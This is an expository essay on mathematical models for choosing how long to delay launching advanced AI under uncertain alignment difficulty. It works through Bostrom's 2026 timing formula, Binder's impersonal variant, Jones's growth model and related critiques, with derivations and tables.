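# Models of How Long to Slow Down AI When the Difficulty of Alignment Is Unknown

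## What does it mean to choose the length of a slowdown?

A few philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of when to launch a very capable AI system if nobody knows how hard it is to make that system safe. "Very capable" means, roughly, better than the best human experts in practically every field. Authors call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and the choice of term makes little difference to the models. The decision-maker can launch now, later or never. Safety researchers keep working in the meantime, so a later launch should carry a smaller chance of disaster.

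A slowdown delays the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a successful superintelligence might remove. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery could kill the patient. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates while the patient waits. The patient must choose how long to wait, and the equivalent choice for AI is the pause length, which is the time between the date when developers could launch advanced AI and the date when they choose to launch it.

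A real launch would probably be a string of smaller advances and deployments. Bostrom concedes this and keeps a single launch date because it makes the trade-off easier to see. Other models stretch out the development itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three competing labs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Racing, they take 18 months. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69. The slowdown is then 51 months long, although no lab ever stops work. (Gan describes these inputs as a scenario and does not offer them as estimates.)

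Waiting is meant to reduce the danger of misalignment. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, gets harder as systems improve because people lose the ability to judge what the systems are doing. *Core views on AI safety*, by the AI company Anthropic, compares this to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If a system has the wrong goals and is powerful enough, it could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of control. The catastrophe probability at launch, written P(t), is the chance that a launch at time t leads to such a disaster.

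### Three measures of difficulty

The models contain no description of alignment research as such. A number stands in for its difficulty, and authors have used three different numbers.

The initial risk, written p0, is the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI were launched today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) illustrates how people estimate it by choosing a figure between two bounds, without any measurement. McAleese thought the risk might be 90 percent or higher with no alignment work at all. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over this century at about 10 percent, but he assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce it first. McAleese reasoned that the risk of an immediate launch in 2022 should lie between these figures and settled on 50 percent, which he called very uncertain.

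Difficulty can also mean slowness, that is, how little a year of research achieves. McAleese guessed that each year would take about one percentage point off the risk, so that an initial 50 percent would take about 50 years to remove. Bostrom instead lets research remove a fixed share of whatever risk remains. That share is the rate of safety progress, written g. If g is 10 percent, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 after one year and to 40.5 after two. (The formulas use a continuous version of the same rate, written r, which comes to about 0.105 when g is 10 percent.)

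A third approach is to count the work that must be finished before launch is safe. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that safety takes some unknown amount of research spending. If researchers have done that much by the time AGI arrives, it is safe, and otherwise everyone dies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead has danger fall gradually, treating safety knowledge as a stock and assuming that each fixed addition to it halves the danger. In his scenario the final AI, without protection, is about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator would allow, so reaching the limit takes 5.8 halvings. With all of a lab's computing power on safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the whole job takes about 17 months. If research were half as productive, the job would take twice as long.

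### A distribution over difficulty

Nobody knows the right value for any of these numbers, and experts disagree widely. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* starts from a spectrum by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, which runs from alignment being very easy to its being impossible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares points on the same spectrum to the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. It describes the Apollo level as still very possible and the P versus NP level as doubtful.

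A probability distribution over difficulty assigns a probability to each possible difficulty, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy and today's methods already suffice, a 30 percent chance that it is medium and needs ten more years of work, and a 20 percent chance that it is hard and needs fifty. Suppose also that launching before the work is complete causes disaster. Launching today then carries a 50 percent risk, because it fails in the medium and hard cases. After ten years it fails only in the hard case, so the risk is 20 percent, and after fifty years the risk is zero.

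So a distribution over required work produces both an initial risk and a path along which the risk falls, which is why models can move between the three measures. The path matters a good deal. All three of the following begin at 50 percent:

| Years waited | One point a year (McAleese) | 10 percent of the remaining risk a year | Easy, medium or hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
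| 1 | 49% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

Two people who both give an immediate launch a 50% chance of going well can therefore disagree completely about a ten-year pause. In the easy-medium-hard case, waiting longer also helps only when it allows enough work for the next level of difficulty. The average amount of work needed is 13 years, but waiting 13 years is no better than waiting 10.

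The shape of the path also determines whether a model produces a moderate pause. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, starting from 50 percent, the first year reduces risk by five percentage points, the tenth by about two, and the twentieth by less than one. The downside of waiting another year does not shrink in the same way, so the best pause ends when it outweighs the reduction in risk. On McAleese's straight line, every year removes the same one point. If waiting is clearly worthwhile this year, it will usually be worthwhile next year too, so the best choice tends to be either launching at once or waiting until the problem is solved.

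### Hazard, expected value and discounting

To weigh such gains against the cost of waiting, the models borrow three tools from statistics and economics.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard of catastrophe is 1 percent a month. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is slightly under 12 percent because the catastrophe can only happen once. Background hazard is the yearly chance of loss from causes that exist without advanced AI. Depending on the model, it is either the chance that an individual dies, written m0, or the much smaller chance that humanity goes extinct, written h. If the hazard is constant, life expectancy is its inverse, so a person with 40 years left on average has an m0 of 1/40, or 2.5 percent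 a year.

Gan separates two kinds of hazard from AI itself, following a distinction in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard accumulates for as long as an AI of a given capability operates. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable AI, regardless of how fast the advance happens.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, launching now gives 0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 0 = 700 expected years of life, against 40 for never launching. On these numbers, launching now is better than never launching unless the risk is above roughly 97 percent. But choosing the length of a pause also requires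 comparing these two options with launching later, for example in five years. A convenient reference case for that comparison uses the same numbers, with 50 percent as the initial risk, and adds safety progress of 10 percent a year.

Discounting gives less weight to benefits further in the future. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for e^(−0.03 × 100), or about 5 percent, of a year of life today. Most of the 1,400 years are very far off, so discounting removes much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom finds that it makes the best launch date later, unless life after launch is also much better than life now.

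### How the models arose

The modern discussion starts with an argument about what is lost through delay in general, not delay to AI in particular. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in colonising the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most conservative assumptions. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only around 1 percent of the total, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth more than that. He made an exception for the person-affecting view, which (roughly) counts only the interests of people who already exist. Speed matters too on that view, because these people die while they wait. The impersonal view also counts everyone who may exist in future.

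*Astronomical Waste* favours safety over speed but gives no launch date. According to Bostrom's later account of the literature, Binder (2021) presented a minimal timing model in which the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Anyone willing to supply the inputs can use a condition like this to calculate how long a slowdown should last.

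*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024) uses growth theory to calculate how long society should run an advanced AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, the answer at a risk of 1 percent a year is 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction in that time. At 2 percent a year, the answer is not to run it at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and the main finding is how much the answer changes between them. The 40 years are time spent running the AI, not pausing it, but Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses. His precise-looking results contained an error for more than a year. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on local optima and missed the global ones. The corrected code gives non-zero pauses in some cases.

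Bostrom's 2026 paper computes delays from the standpoint of people alive today, and most of them are under ten years. In two papers from the same year, Gan examines the question within AI companies, where safety research, capability research and paying customers compete for the same chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he also drops the assumption that the planner knows how productive safety research is.

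Much of the writing on slowing AI does not calculate how long a slowdown should last. McAleese's argument addresses whether to speed up or slow down from the current position, but not when to stop. If natural disasters such as asteroid strikes were the only other threat, a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point and add 0.0001 points of natural risk, so delay would be good. If the other threats added more than about one point a year, speeding up would be good. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom sets out to answer, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, which supports a pause without choosing its length. A formal model may also answer only a related question. The essay on AI timelines and urgency uses a full optimisation to find how fast donors should spend on safety research, around 3 percent of their capital a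 year near the expected arrival of AGI, but it treats the arrival date as outside anyone's control.

Even the models that compute a length give different kinds of answer. Some give a fixed pause, a number of years chosen in advance that later evidence does not change. Others give a conditional policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep waiting in each state of the evidence. Bostrom works out both, and adds that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, because no one has the sole control over timing that the models assume.

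## How does a simple model turn beliefs about risk into a pause length?

An appendix to Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a formula that calculates a pause length from only four numbers: the initial risk p0, the yearly rate of safety progress g, the death rate before launch m0 and the death rate after a successful launch m1.

Bostrom's model includes death rates because he compares developing AGI to heart surgery, in reply to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, so almost any risk of playing is foolish, but a patient who refuses heart surgery still has heart disease. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, since everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. His model therefore counts deaths both before and after AGI is launched, and the best launch date is the one that leaves people with the most years of life on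 average.

A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that this patient never gets a say. A planner picks the date by adding up life-years, which leaves out other things people want, such as a world that goes on after them. Bostrom replied that one can work out how a choice affects a given set of interests without settling who ought to choose. He added that he considers the person-affecting view only a possible part of the truth. That seems a fair defence of the calculation, but it does less to defend the analogy, because a failed operation kills one patient who agreed to it, while a failed launch kills everybody.

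### Launch now or never

The 97 percent threshold for launching today rather than never follows from the two life expectancies, 40 years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. (Bostrom gets the 40 by taking a global life expectancy of about 73, subtracting a median age of a little over 30, and rounding.) Writing x for the chance of failure, launching gives more expected life when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

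which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 percent. In terms of death rates the threshold is 1 − m1/m0, so only the ratio of the two life expectancies matters. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, perhaps because ageing turned out to be hard to stop, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom told a critic that the 97 percent figure marks the point up to which launching raises life expectancy, given the assumptions, and not an acceptable level of risk. The critic had noticed that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept the second launch. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random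 part of the population differently from letting technology proceed, even where the totals match. He is probably right, but any such reason has to come from outside the model, which contains only average years of life.

A second problem matters more for the length of a pause. Even if launching now is much better than never launching, that doesn't show whether launching next year would be better still.

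### Adding time

To compare launch dates, Bostrom lets the risk fall while researchers work:

P(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g)

Expected years of life for someone alive today, if launch happens at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − P(t)) · (1/m1)

The first term is the average number of years a person lives before the launch. It is a little less than t because some people die during the wait, so a ten-year wait yields 8.8 years. The second term is the product of the probability that a person is alive at the launch, e^(−m0·t), the probability that the launch goes well, 1 − P(t), and the number of years the person then gets, 1/m1, or 1,400.

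The table below shows the formula's results for the reference case (p0 of 50 percent, g of 10 percent a year, 40 and 1,400 years). The chance of reaching life after the launch is the value in the second column multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

| Years waited | Still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching life after launch | Expected years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
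| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 1 | 98% | 45% | 54% | 752 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 | 69% | 10% | 62% | 876 |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 46% | 668 |
| 50 | 29% | 0.3% | 29% | 429 |

The last two columns rise and fall together because nearly all of the expected life comes after the launch. Choosing the date is therefore almost the same as maximising a person's chance of being alive after the launch. The best date balances the risk of dying during the wait against the risk of dying in the launch.

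### The stopping rule

To find the best date exactly, differentiate E(t) with respect to t:

E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) − (m0/m1) · e^(−m0·t) + (p0 · (m0 + r)/m1) · e^(−(m0 + r)t)

At the best date this slope is zero. Multiplying through by m1 · e^(m0·t), which is always positive and so does not move the zero, leaves

m1 − m0 + p0 · (m0 + r) · e^(−rt) = 0

The factor p0 · e^(−rt) is just P(t), the risk at launch. So the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

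P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

and solving for the time gives Bostrom's formula:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0 · (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below P*, and the best choice is to launch at once. Only one date can satisfy the zero condition because its left-hand side shrinks steadily as t grows, so E(t) rises to a single peak and then declines.

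The rule can be checked by comparing what one more year of waiting gains and loses in the reference case. At the start, research lowers the risk by about 5.3 percentage points a year (r times P), and each point is worth 14 years of life, so a year of delay gains about 74 expected years per person, plus the one year that people live in the meantime. But 2.5 percent of people die each year and miss a launch worth 700 expected years to them, an average loss of 17.5 years. By the time the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, another year of research gains only about 27.5 years, plus the one, and the launch is worth about 1,140 years, so the loss has risen to 28.5 and equals the gain. The loss grows during the pause because the launch becomes safer, so people who die in the tenth year miss a better chance than people who die in the first.

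This is close to Binder's condition, which compares the yearly improvement in safety with the background hazard. In the reference case, the chance of a good launch is growing by 2.4 percent a year at the best launch date, and the death rate is 2.5 percent. The two rates differ slightly because years lived before the launch also have value.

The risk level at which to launch, P*, does not depend on the initial risk, p0. Two people who agree on how fast research works but disagree on how dangerous AI is today should therefore launch at the same level of risk. They disagree only about how long it takes to get there, and the difference is surprisingly small. Each doubling of the initial risk adds ln 2/r years to the wait, which is 6.6 years at 10 percent annual progress. Raising the estimate of initial risk from 50 to 95 percent lengthens the pause from 9.4 years to 15.5.

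The same feature disposes of a worry that a reader raised under the forum version. Suppose the model is run today and the answer is to wait three years. Run it again next year, with a population that again has 40 years left, and perhaps the answer is three years again, and so on without end. But the risk is lower next year. In the reference case it has fallen to 45 percent, and putting 45 in place of 50 gives a wait of 8.4 years, exactly one less than before. The plan stays put as long as research delivers what the planner expected of it. (Bostrom does think that endless postponement could happen for other reasons, for example if the people in charge at each date are always healthy enough to prefer waiting.)

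### The reference case

With m0 of 0.025, m1 of 0.000714 and r of 0.105, the launch threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent, and the formula gives a pause of 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the pause, and the survivors then face a risk of roughly one in five at launch. Even so, a person alive at the start has a 64 percent chance of surviving both the pause and the launch, compared with a 50 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch.

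Expected years change little near the best pause length. Pausing for either 5 or 15 years gives about 875 expected years, within 4 percent of the maximum, and a pause has to last nearly 28 years to be as bad as none. So "9.4 years" is better read as "somewhere between 5 and 15", even for someone who is sure of all four inputs. Bostrom advises readers of the forum version not to fixate on the specific numbers.

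In this model, replacing the 1,400-year lifespan after launch with an unlimited one shortens the reference pause only from 9.4 years to 9.1. With an unlimited lifespan, m1 is zero and the threshold becomes m0/(m0 + r). A longer life after launch makes dying during the pause and a failed launch worse in the same proportion, so the two effects mostly cancel. Some readers criticized the 1,400-year figure. One complained that it looked chosen to make the tables interesting, and that a million or a billion years would have given "launch immediately" for all but extreme inputs. Bostrom conceded that he picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but the claim about a billion years is wrong for this model.

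When success adds few years of life, the size of the gain affects the best pause length. If success raises life expectancy only to 60 years and the other reference inputs stay the same, the best plan is to pause for about 19.5 years and launch at a risk of 6.4 percent, which gives about 50 expected years. Launching today gives 30 and never launching gives 40, so comparing only those two options would favour never launching and rule out a later launch that is worthwhile. At 1,400 years, the same comparison favours launching at once, although a nine-year wait is better.

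One assumption behind the 9.4 years probably makes it too short. The model gives everybody the same constant death rate, the inverse of 40 years, so 2.5 percent of people die every year from the first year on. Real people mostly die old. At Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is under 1 percent of a population of some eight billion. A constant rate gets the average lifespan right and puts too many of the deaths in the early years, which are the years a pause would cover. If the death rate among people alive today were 1 percent a year at the time of the decision, the threshold would be about 8 percent risk, and research would take some 17 years to get there. (The correction cannot be exact without a model of how an ageing population dies, but the direction is clear.)

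Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who finds AI accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism. That description fits the reference case poorly, because nine years is a long time for an industry to hold back a finished product, and correcting for real death rates makes the pause longer. It fits better where research is slow.

### Why fast and slow research both shorten the wait

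Alignment can be harder because the initial risk is higher or because research is slower. In the formula, a higher initial risk lengthens the pause. As research gets slower, the pause first lengthens and then shortens sharply.

The following waits, in years, come from putting each pair of inputs into the published formula. With one exception, they match Bostrom's table wherever the same inputs appear there.

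| Risk removed per year | Launch once risk is down to | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 |
| 1% | 69% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 32% | launch now | 8.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 25% | 8% | 3.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
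| 50% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

(The exception is a 95 percent risk with 1 percent progress, where the printed table has 14.3 years, the same as the cell beside it. A reader who re-coded the model pointed out that it should be about 31.4, and the formula bears that out.)

In the bottom rows, the launch has to wait until the risk is down to 1 or 3 percent, but research gets there quickly. In the top rows, research is so slow that people die faster than the launch gets safer. If the initial risk is 50 percent, research has to remove about 2.3 percent of the risk a year for a pause to break even. Below that rate, the best choice is to launch immediately, despite a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. At a rate of 2 percent, a year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, but deaths during that year lower the chance of reaching life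 after the launch by 1.25 points. If the initial risk is 20 percent, research has to remove at least 9 percent of it a year before any pause is worthwhile.

McAleese's guesses, a 50 percent risk that falls by one point a year, are on the side of this line that favors launching now. Launching now gives 700 expected years, and waiting 50 years until the risk is gone gives 430. McAleese drew the opposite conclusion from the same two numbers because a year's delay in that model adds only a little natural risk, whereas in this one it means that one person in forty dies. The conclusions differ because the models count different things as losses, so a better estimate of alignment difficulty would not settle the disagreement.

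Between the extremes there is a rate of progress that makes the wait as long as it can be. Treat t* as a function of r, set its derivative to zero, and the longest wait turns out to equal 1/(m0 + r), with r at its worst value:

| Initial risk | Longest justified wait | Rate of progress that produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 9 months | 72% a year |
| 20% | 3.3 years | 24% a year |
| 50% | 9.6 years | 7.6% a year |
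| 80% | 20 years | 2.5% a year |
| 95% | 32 years | 0.6% a year |

These ceilings are, to my mind's ear, the most useful thing in the model for anyone arguing over a proposed pause.

Within this model, someone who puts today's risk at 50 percent cannot justify a fixed pause of twenty years, whatever they believe about the speed of research. They would have to change another input, such as the size of the prize or the death rate. For example, medicine that raised life expectancy before launch from 40 years to 80 would lengthen the reference pause to about 15 years. Discounting, quality of life and concern for future generations also change the answer, as does uncertainty about the inputs, since every figure here was calculated for a planner who knows them.

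The expression 1/(m0 + r) also caps the whole table, because it can never exceed 1/m0, which is 40 years. For any initial risk below 97.1 percent, the longest pause this model can justify is therefore shorter than the life expectancy of the people waiting.

The waits near that cap add little safety. At a 95 percent initial risk and the rate of progress that produces the longest wait, 32 years of research lower the risk only to 78 percent, and 55 percent of the people alive at the start die in the meantime. The formula still gives such a long pause because it doubles a person's chance of living past the launch, from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

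### When the answer is never

If research makes no progress (r = 0), the timing model gives the same threshold as the launch-or-never model. The risk stays at p0 however long the launch is delayed, so the best choice is to launch immediately if p0 is below 97.1 percent and never to launch if it is above. In Bostrom's table, "Never" appears in only one cell, where the initial risk is 99 percent and there is no progress.

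The formula gives a finite wait as long as there is some progress, however small. At a 99 percent risk, the wait is 35.5 years if progress is 1 percent a year, 58 years if it is 0.1 percent, and about 229 years if it is 0.01 percent. Under the model's death rate, only one in 300 of the original population would still be alive after 229 years, so for the people the model counts, a wait that long is practically the same as a permanent ban. For risks above 97.1 percent, there is no longest justified wait, because the pause grows without limit as research slows.

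In these calculations, p0 is the chance that the launch kills everyone, which could be lower than the chance that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97 percent. He thinks it could plausibly be as high as 100 percent under his assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain and want a treaty with no end date, but they do not quite belong in the "never" corner. As Bostrom reads them, they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers, which means that they expect safety research to make some progress. In the model's terms, their p0 is near 99 percent and their g is small but positive.

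If g is 0.1 percent a year, by the formula they should wait 58 years and then launch at a 93 percent risk of killing everyone. They would surely refuse. Launching comes out ahead at that point because the people still alive would have 40 years each without a launch, while a 6.6 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 92 years. The calculation is correct, so anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to object to how the model values these outcomes.

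## Whose interests does the model count, and how much does that change the answer?

Under Bostrom's formula, launching AI can be the better choice even at a 93 percent risk of killing everyone, because the formula counts only people alive today and values only the years they live. In the reference case, the best pause can be under two years or over a century, depending on the objective.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

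On the impersonal view, delay is expensive only if humanity might go extinct while it waits. Binder's 2021 model contains only that danger and the safety gained by waiting. Let h be the background hazard of extinction, for example from engineered pandemics. The chance that humanity gets a good long-term future by launching at time t is

S(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − P(t))

The first factor is the chance that humanity still exists at time t, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Differentiating gives

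S′(t) = e^(−ht) · [−P′(t) − h · (1 − P(t))]

so waiting improves humanity's chances as long as

−P′(t)/(1 − P(t)) > h

The left-hand side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a good launch. If a year of research raises that chance from 90 to 90.9 percent, the gain is 1 percent, and the year is worth waiting for if the chance of extinction during it is below 1 percent. The condition holds however the risk falls. If it falls at the constant rate r, the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

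P* = h/(h + r)

which happens at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0 · (h + r)/h]

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the reference case gives a pause of about 38 years, a launch risk of 0.9 percent, and a 95 percent chance of a good future for humanity. That chance falls to 81 percent if the launch comes after 9.4 years, the best date for people alive today, and to 50 percent if it comes immediately.

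This is Bostrom's formula with h in place of m0 and an unlimited life after launch, so the only mathematical difference between the two views is the hazard of waiting.

| Background hazard per year | Launch once risk is down to | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001% (natural disasters only, McAleese's figure) | 0.001% | 103 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
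| 2.5% (an individual's death rate) | 19% | 9 years |

Each tenfold cut in the hazard h lengthens the pause by about 22 years, so a planner whose estimate of h is off by a factor of ten gets the pause wrong by about that much. That is a large error, but much smaller than a tenfold mistake might suggest.

The two views differ most when research is slow. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, launching at once is best for people alive today, while waiting 170 years is best for humanity. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the longest optimal wait at any rate of progress is 232 years on the impersonal view and 9.6 years on the person-affecting view. The views still differ when the initial risk is low. At 5 percent, it is best for people alive today to launch immediately and best for humanity to wait 16 years.

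The launch date that is best for humanity is worse for the present generation than no pause at all. It requires a 38-year pause, during which 61 percent of the people alive at the start die. Someone alive at the start can expect to live about 565 more years, compared with 700 under an immediate launch.

The 38 years is, if anything, too short, because Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the background hazard completely. If it only halved the hazard, there would be less to gain from launching, and the pause would lengthen to 44 years.

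Binder also points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they apply a larger hazard to waiting. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of 9 percent, about ten times the level that is best for humanity. Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique could increase the danger if it brings the risk below the level the government accepts but not below the level that is best for humanity. That doesn't quite follow in the smooth version of the model, because the government would have launched anyway once ordinary research had brought the risk down to 9 percent, and with the technique it may launch at 5 percent. The conclusion requires an extra premise, for example that other people would have used the additional time to persuade the government not to launch.

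### Impatience and a better life

Even if only living people count, there are several ways to add up what happens to them. The 9.4 years leave out discounting. Bostrom adds it in the form of pure impatience. (The chance of dying first is already in the death rates, so he doesn't count it again.) With a discount rate ρ, the launch threshold becomes

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

At 3 percent a year, this lowers the threshold from 18.6 to 15.1 percent and lengthens the reference pause from 9.4 years to 11.3.

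Discounting at 3 percent changes the best pause by only two years, but it has a much larger effect on the value of launching. It makes 40 expected years worth about 18 and 1,400 expected years worth about 33, so a successful launch multiplies the value of a life by 1.8 instead of 35. Launching immediately at a 50 percent risk becomes worse than never launching (16 discounted years against 18), and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The best pause changes so little because discounting has two opposite effects. It reduces the benefit that people miss if they die during the wait, which favours waiting, but it also makes the benefit worth less for each year it is delayed.

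The second effect takes over if life after the launch is better as well as longer. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Bostrom defines

A = q0/(m0 + ρ), B = m0 + ρ, C = q1/(m1 + ρ)

where A is the discounted value of a life without any launch, and C is the value of a life after a good one. His threshold then rearranges to

P* = (1 − A/C) · B/(B + r)

The table gives the resulting pause in the reference case.

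| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Discounting the future lengthens the best pause in the top row and shortens it in every other row. At a 3 percent discount rate, the effect changes direction when life after the launch is only about 23 percent better than life now. Whether discounting supports caution therefore depends on the assumed quality of life after the launch.

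The effect of quality levels off, and the bottom row shows the limit. As C grows, A/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches B/(B + r), which is 34 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. As with an unlimited lifespan, a better outcome makes dying during the pause and a failed launch worse in the same proportion, so the best pause is the one that maximises the chance of reaching that outcome. The limit is Binder's formula, with the death rate plus the discount rate as the hazard. In the reference case, even an infinitely good outcome therefore justifies a pause of three or four years at a 3 percent discount rate.

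### Risk aversion over lifespan

All these calculations count a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years of life as exactly as good as a certain 700 years. But Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately.

He models this with a standard utility function, in which the value of x years (discounted and adjusted for quality) is proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ measures how fast extra years lose value. Health economists estimate γ at between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he takes 0.26 as the middle value. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the reference pause from 6.7 years to about 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25 percent to 21. The low and high estimates of γ give pauses of roughly 7.7 and 9.0 years.

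This is fairly mild caution. A person with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would turn down Bostrom's coin flip, but would accept it if heads brought 102 years instead of 80. Offered 1,400 undiscounted years, the same person would accept a 93 percent chance of immediate death. The estimates presumably come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people feel about living for a millennium. Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, which puts an upper limit on the value of extra years. He sets it to match the other function at the scale of his discounted prize, where it gives similar pauses. It implies considerably more caution when discounting is low and life after launch is very good, because the prize's value is then close to the limit.

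### When the benefit is income

The limit on utility does far more work in Jones's model of how long to run a risky AI that speeds up economic growth. One more year of running it raises consumption by a fraction g and costs the yearly extinction risk δ times the value of the lives at stake. So the planner stops when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6. If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent, the AI should run until v reaches 10.

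How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income is worth the same, v rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which is why the AI runs for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a curvature parameter, γ, of 1. (This γ applies to consumption within a year, whereas Bostrom's applies to years of life.) If the curvature parameter is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent, so the AI runs for only 4.5 years and the total risk is 4 percent. If it is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years.

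Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. In Jones's calibration for γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 units at today's average American consumption and can never be worth more than 7. Even infinite wealth would add at most one unit, which is too little to justify much risk.

Jones then asks how high a risk of extinction is worth accepting if adopting AI is a now-or-never choice with a single, immediate risk. He assumes that incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and that AI either raises this to 10 percent or makes consumption infinite at once (a "singularity"). He also varies whether AI halves the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year.

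| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, while longer lives raise it greatly. Jones discounts at an effective 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This raises the value of the future by a factor of 2/1.5, so a planner who counts only this gain accepts any risk below 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. In the lower rows, most of the acceptable risk beyond 25 percent is the small contribution from income.

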